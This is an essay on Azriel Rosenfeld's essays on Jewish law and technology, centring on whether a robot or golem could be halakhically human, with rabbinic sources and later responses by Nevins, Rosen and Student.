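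Takeo Kanade was the first recipient, and the committee has given the award every two years since. Horn received it in 2009 and Ullman in 2019, for careers that began with the MIT dissertations Rosenfeld had listed as firsts. The 2025 recipient, the most recent, is Rama Chellappa, who works on recognizing people by their faces and gait. He wrote several papers on computer vision with Rosenfeld in the 1990s and chaired Maryland's department of electrical and computer engineering from 2011 to 2018, according to the University of Maryland.

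## Could a machine be human in Jewish law?

Rosenfeld published most of his essays on Jewish law in *Tradition*, a journal of the Orthodox Rabbinical Council of America. They dealt with technology that was new or did not yet exist. The essays were not responsa, and in *The Sabbath and the Space Age* (1965) he said he did not intend to decide the law. An astronaut in orbit may see a sunset every ninety minutes, so if seven sunsets make a week, he would have a ninety-minute Sabbath every ten and a half hours. Rosenfeld found a precedent near the poles, where Jews keep the Sabbath by the clock when the sun does not set. He proposed that the Sabbath follows whatever days the local community lives by. An astronaut would therefore go by the clock, while colonists on Mars would probably keep the slightly longer Martian day.

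He approached medicine in the same way. In *Refrigeration, Resuscitation and the Resurrection* (1967) he found good grounds for freezing people who had just died of incurable diseases, because the duty to save life overrides the duty to bury the dead promptly. He also argued that a person whom doctors could revive is not legally dead, so his wife could not remarry. *Generation, Gestation, and Judaism* (1971) concerns moving a fetus from one woman's womb to another's. He thought the law would permit this, and that the biological mother would remain the legal mother no matter how early the transfer took place, since according to the Talmud the soul arrives at conception. In *Judaism and Gene Design* (1972) he supported using genetics to improve children. One of his precedents was Rabbi Yohanan, who used to sit where women left the ritual bath so that they would see him and have sons as handsome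 and learned as he was. Lewis Solomon, who quotes this precedent in *The Quest for Designer Children*, points out that Yohanan may have meant this only as advice.

### Parentage, form and intelligence

In *Religion and the Robot* (1966), Rosenfeld asked what makes a being human. He was sure that the computers of his day could not think, and he considered artificial intelligence somewhat oversold. But he knew of no reason in principle why engineers could not build an intelligent machine, even if it had to be as complex as a brain. He wanted the religious question discussed long before anyone had to act on it.

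Rosenfeld borrowed his definition of intelligence from the mathematician Alan Turing. An interrogator converses by teletype with a computer that pretends to be a person. If the interrogator cannot detect the deception, however long and ingeniously he tries, the computer is intelligent. Rosenfeld called such a computer a robot. His test has no time limit, but in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen reported results from five-minute chats. Judges who chatted with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a character, took the model for the human 73% of the time.

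Rosenfeld expected such a robot to demand civil rights and claim an immortal soul. It might even ask to convert to Judaism. Science could not refute the claim to a soul, because no instrument detects one. He therefore turned to halakhah and weighed three possible requirements for being human: human parentage, human form and intelligence.

Rosenfeld linked intelligence to the soul through Genesis, which says that Adam became "a living soul". The ancient Aramaic translation renders this as "a speaking spirit", and Rashi, the standard medieval commentator, explained that intelligence and speech set people apart from animals. Since a parrot can also talk, Rosenfeld took "speaking" to mean the ability to communicate, and noted that this is very close to Turing's test.

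He looked at rulings on homicide to find out which requirements the law actually imposes. A creature is human if killing it is murder, and not human if anyone may kill it.

Human form is neither necessary nor sufficient for being human in Jewish law. In the Mishnah, the early code on which the Talmud comments, the sages rule that a newborn without human form "is not a child". About 1800, someone asked Eleazar Fleckeles, a rabbi in Prague, about a boy with a large red growth like a crown, eyes high on his forehead and a mouth just below them, and suggested that the Mishnah might permit letting him die. Fleckeles answered that the sages were discussing only whether the birth made the mother ritually unclean, and that harming the child or indirectly causing his death would come under murder. The Talmud briefly considers a creature with human form and an animal mother, but asks only whether people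 may eat it if it is found unborn in the slaughtered mother.

Intelligence fails as a requirement in much the same way. In the seventeenth century Jacob Hagiz wondered whether killing a deaf-mute or a mentally incapable person was a punishable crime, but left the matter for further study. The *Mishnah Berurah*, a later and very influential code, rejects the suggestion. One breaks the Sabbath to save such people, and murdering them carries the death penalty.

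Rosenfeld concluded that human parentage is sufficient to make a child human, even one without human form or intelligence. Whether a robot could be human depends on whether human parentage is also necessary.

Rosenfeld first considered natural creatures. The Mishnah mentions a wild animal, the *adnei ha-sadeh*, which one commentator identified as the orangutan. One sage held that its corpse defiles people as a human corpse does, but commentators describe how hunters killed it and never suggest that this was murder. Rashi's text of another passage says that dolphins can interbreed with humans, but Rosenfeld found no ruling on the offspring. He thought it unlikely that any land animal was legally human, since the Talmud would surely have mentioned it. He admitted that this argument from silence was weaker for sea creatures and much weaker for extraterrestrials.

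### Rava's golem

The Talmud has a precedent for artificial creatures in tractate Sanhedrin (65b). The sage Rava made a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira spoke to him and got no answer, so Zeira declared the man artificial and told him to return to his dust. In the next story, two sages studied the Book of Creation, a work on mystical combinations of letters, and made a calf.

Commentators disagreed about how Rava had made his golem. Rashi thought he had used the Book of Creation, another commentator suggested magic, and a third wrote of natural means. Given this disagreement, Rosenfeld saw little reason for the law to distinguish between golems by how they were made. Since Zeira was free to destroy Rava's golem, it was not human, and the same seemed to follow for robots.

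But rabbis had returned to the golem in their responsa. Zvi Ashkenazi (1660–1718), known as the Hakham Tzevi, asked whether a golem could count toward a minyan, the quorum of ten for public prayer. His family credited an ancestor, Elijah of Chelm, with making one. Nevins (2019) translates his reasoning in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*. The Talmud likens raising an orphan to giving birth to him, so a righteous man's handiwork might count as his offspring, and therefore as Jewish. The Hakham Tzevi decided that a golem could not count, because Zeira would not have destroyed one that could.

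His son Jacob Emden added another reason. Deaf-mutes, the mentally incapable and children do not count toward a minyan, although they are Jews and killing them is a crime, so a golem with no intelligence at all cannot count either. Emden compared Rava's golem to a dog trained to run errands and called it an animal in human shape.

In their rulings on the case, Emden and several other authorities looked for reasons, beyond the Hakham Tzevi's, to exclude the golem. Rosenfeld noticed that nearly all of them said it lacked intelligence, but none said it lacked human parents. He inferred that an intelligent golem, such as a robot that could have answered Zeira, "might well have been regarded as human".

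### Objections

This argument has some force, because the golem obviously had no parents. A rabbi who thought that only people can produce people would have had little reason to discuss its intelligence.

It is still an argument from silence, which Rosenfeld had just treated with caution when discussing dolphins. The rabbis were discussing a golem that could not speak, so they had no need to say how they would judge one that could. Excluding a creature because it lacks intelligence does not show that intelligence would be enough to include it. Emden's argument also concerns the minyan, from which he excludes some people, so his reason need not be a definition of humanity.

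The Hakham Tzevi did consider descent as a possible bar. In Nevins's translation, he begins by asking whether a golem is disqualified because the Bible speaks of sanctifying God "amongst the children of Israel". He did not rest his decision on that verse, however, which helps Rosenfeld's case.

The Hakham Tzevi's view of killing a golem poses a more serious difficulty. The verse in Genesis that forbids bloodshed can be read, with some strain, as referring to "a man within a man", which would protect only someone who grew inside a human mother. Rosenfeld replied that the Hakham Tzevi applied this reading only to the death penalty and did not use it to settle the question of the minyan. That is correct about the minyan. But Rosenfeld reported the point as a suggestion that there "might be no death penalty" for murdering a golem, while in Nevins's translation the Hakham Tzevi says that killing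 one is not murder at all. By Rosenfeld's own test, a creature whose killing is not murder is not human, so even a brilliant golem would not be human.

The Maharsha, a seventeenth-century Polish commentator, wrote that Rava could not create the power of the soul, which is speech. Many readers take this to mean that no one can, in which case an intelligent golem is impossible and its legal status does not matter. Rosenfeld answered with another commentary, the *Yad Ramah*, which says only that Rava had no help from above in giving his creature speech. That leaves open whether someone else might succeed. Rosenfeld advised waiting to see what research on artificial intelligence would accomplish. This is a sensible reply to a claim about what people can make, but it would not satisfy someone who believes that a machine could converse perfectly and still have no soul.

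Joseph Rozin's *Zafenat Paneah*, which Rosenfeld discussed in his 1977 essay, contains the broadest exclusion. Rozin held that a golem made with the Book of Creation belongs to no existing category, neither man nor animal, and that the commandments do not apply to it. Rosenfeld replied that this would not cover a golem made by natural means. His reply fits Rozin's wording but conflicts with his own 1966 essay, where he saw little reason to distinguish golems by how they were made. If the method does matter, Rosenfeld can set Rozin aside, but he can also infer less about computers from rulings on mystical golems.

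### Copies and the off switch

*Human Identity* (1977) draws on a better source, Gershon Hanokh Leiner's *Sidrei Taharot*, which a rabbi named David Shapiro had pointed out to Rosenfeld. Leiner asked whether a dead golem makes people ritually unclean as a human corpse does. To explain how Zeira knew that he was facing a golem and not a deaf-mute, Leiner wrote that a deaf-mute has the basic power of speech but a defective mouth, whereas the golem lacked the power altogether. He added that if the righteous created a complete man, that man would have the legal status of a true one and could even be counted in a minyan.

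Leiner thought only someone free of sin could do this. Rosenfeld assumed that the condition applied to supernatural methods and not to advanced technology.

He now wrote that "virtually all the authorities agree" that an intelligent golem would be human in every respect. His sources do not support so strong a claim. Leiner says it outright, but Emden's view is an inference, and Rosenfeld wrote only that the Maharsha "might agree". Isaiah Horowitz took the opposite view. He defended Joseph's brothers in the Bible against a charge of fornication by explaining that they had made the woman themselves, and he concluded that such a creature is not human in any respect. Rosenfeld counted this among the opinions on unintelligent golems, although in the story Joseph took her for an ordinary woman.

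He then extended his argument from golems to computers. He reasoned that material should not matter, since the golems in the sources are made of dust, and that shape should not matter either, since a child of human parents is human even without human form. He quoted a passage from the Jerusalem Talmud that ridicules judging by the face: a creature with a human body and an animal's face is reading from the Torah, and someone tells it to come and be slaughtered. He therefore found it "conceivable" that an intelligent computer could be halakhically human, a more guarded conclusion than the one about golems. He no longer offered a precise definition of intelligence. He presumed that chimpanzees who used simple sign language did not have it, and asked where to draw the line.

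The essay also takes up questions that had not come up in 1966. If a machine could scan a man and build an exact duplicate, the duplicate would have the man's memories and believe he was the man. Rosenfeld thought the law could not accept the duplicate as the man, if only because of the man's wife. He proposed treating each duplicate as a new individual with rights like a newborn's. If the scan destroyed the original, that would be murder, however perfect the copy. A stored recording would be only a blueprint.

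He applied the same reasoning to software. If engineers load one program into several identical computers and each becomes intelligent, they have made several individuals. Turning one of them off could be called killing it, even if a perfect recording of the program survives. He added that the legal signs of death would have to be different for a computer, which has no breath or heartbeat.

This fits poorly with his essay on freezing, where he argued that a person whom doctors can revive is not legally dead. A computer that someone can switch on again with its memory intact looks more like the frozen patient than like a dead man whose recording survives. Rosenfeld discussed the surviving recording but not restarting the same machine. The comparison with death works better if someone erases the machine's memory and later reloads the program.

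Much of the rest of the essay is about where a person's identity is located. Rosenfeld favored the brain over the heart, partly because rabbis had debated whether a man with two heads is one person or two, but had never asked the same about a man with two hearts. He speculated that identity might reside in the half of the brain that controls speech. Surgeons had begun to cut the main connection between the halves in some epileptic patients, and he asked whether such a patient might count as two people toward a minyan.

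### Rivaling God

Some religious critics objected to the research itself, comparing people who tried to build intelligent machines or synthesize life with the builders of the Tower of Babel, who wanted to take over God's role. Rosenfeld replied in 1966 that the work did not require this motive, though he thought the motive did exist behind the Iron Curtain. One commentary calls Rava's making of a golem improper, but its reason applies only to invoking divine aid directly. Another begins by saying that making the golem was entirely permissible. The Hebrew word *golem* appears in a psalm, where the speaker says that God saw his unformed self. Rosenfeld ended his reply with "Let us build our golems in the sight of God." In 1977 he again wrote that people should create to emulate God's ways and not to rival him.

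Neither essay warns that intelligent machines might be dangerous. In 1977 Rosenfeld urged caution about duplicating people, but his reason was that society depends on telling people apart. The responsum by Emden that Rosenfeld quotes ends with a cautionary family story about a golem. As Nevins retells it, Elijah of Chelm saw his golem growing and feared that it would destroy the world, so he tore the divine name from its forehead, and the golem scratched his face as he did so.

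### Later writers

Solomon, writing on genetics, was one later reader of Rosenfeld's work on medical questions. *The Halakhic Chapter*, an article in *Tradition* on ovary transplants, also mentions Rosenfeld in its survey of earlier writing. Later readers of his argument about machines are harder to trace.

Daniel Nevins's 2019 responsum, which the Conservative movement's law committee approved 18–0, is the fullest later treatment here. Nevins ruled that machines may help people perform commandments, for example by bringing them ritual objects, but do not become human, much less Jewish. He used the same passages from the Talmud, the Hakham Tzevi and Emden. His section on the golem and his bibliography do not mention Rosenfeld, and he wrote that scholars of halakhah had so far mentioned artificial intelligence without analyzing the field.

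The two men disagree about what conversation can prove. Rosenfeld thought intelligence might be the visible sign of a soul, so a machine that passed an unlimited test would have a serious claim to be human. Nevins wrote that a machine may imitate human reports of awareness and still not be a person, because it cannot love, feel responsible or fear failure. He saw the danger in such a list, since some people lack these abilities too. He answered that, unlike machines, these people still belong to a class of beings who have them. This answer protects disabled people without relying on birth alone, but it assumes that no machine could ever have these abilities, and that was among the things Rosenfeld wanted to leave open.

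In *Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks*, the attorney Michael Rosen recommends the golem as a model for artificial intelligence, but draws nearly the opposite lesson from Zeira's act. He takes it to show that people keep the moral authority to restrain their creations and, if necessary, destroy them. He does not mention Rosenfeld in his discussion of the golem.

Rabbi Gil Student doubts that the golem is a strong enough basis for such arguments. In Jewish Link's *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (2025), which does not cite Rosenfeld either, he observes that a golem is a physical object made by mystical means, while artificial intelligence is code. He finds the Hakham Tzevi's reasoning "hardly rigorous" because it rests on Talmudic stories that need not be taken literally. The objection applies equally to Rosenfeld, who relied on the same story and later rabbis' comments on it.

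Student still thinks the golem helps people ask the right questions. He suggests that a reasoning machine might be bound by the basic laws that keep society in order, such as those against murder and theft, and that people might be forbidden to harm it. The machine would then have some legal protection without being human, a possibility that Rosenfeld's homicide test hardly allows for.
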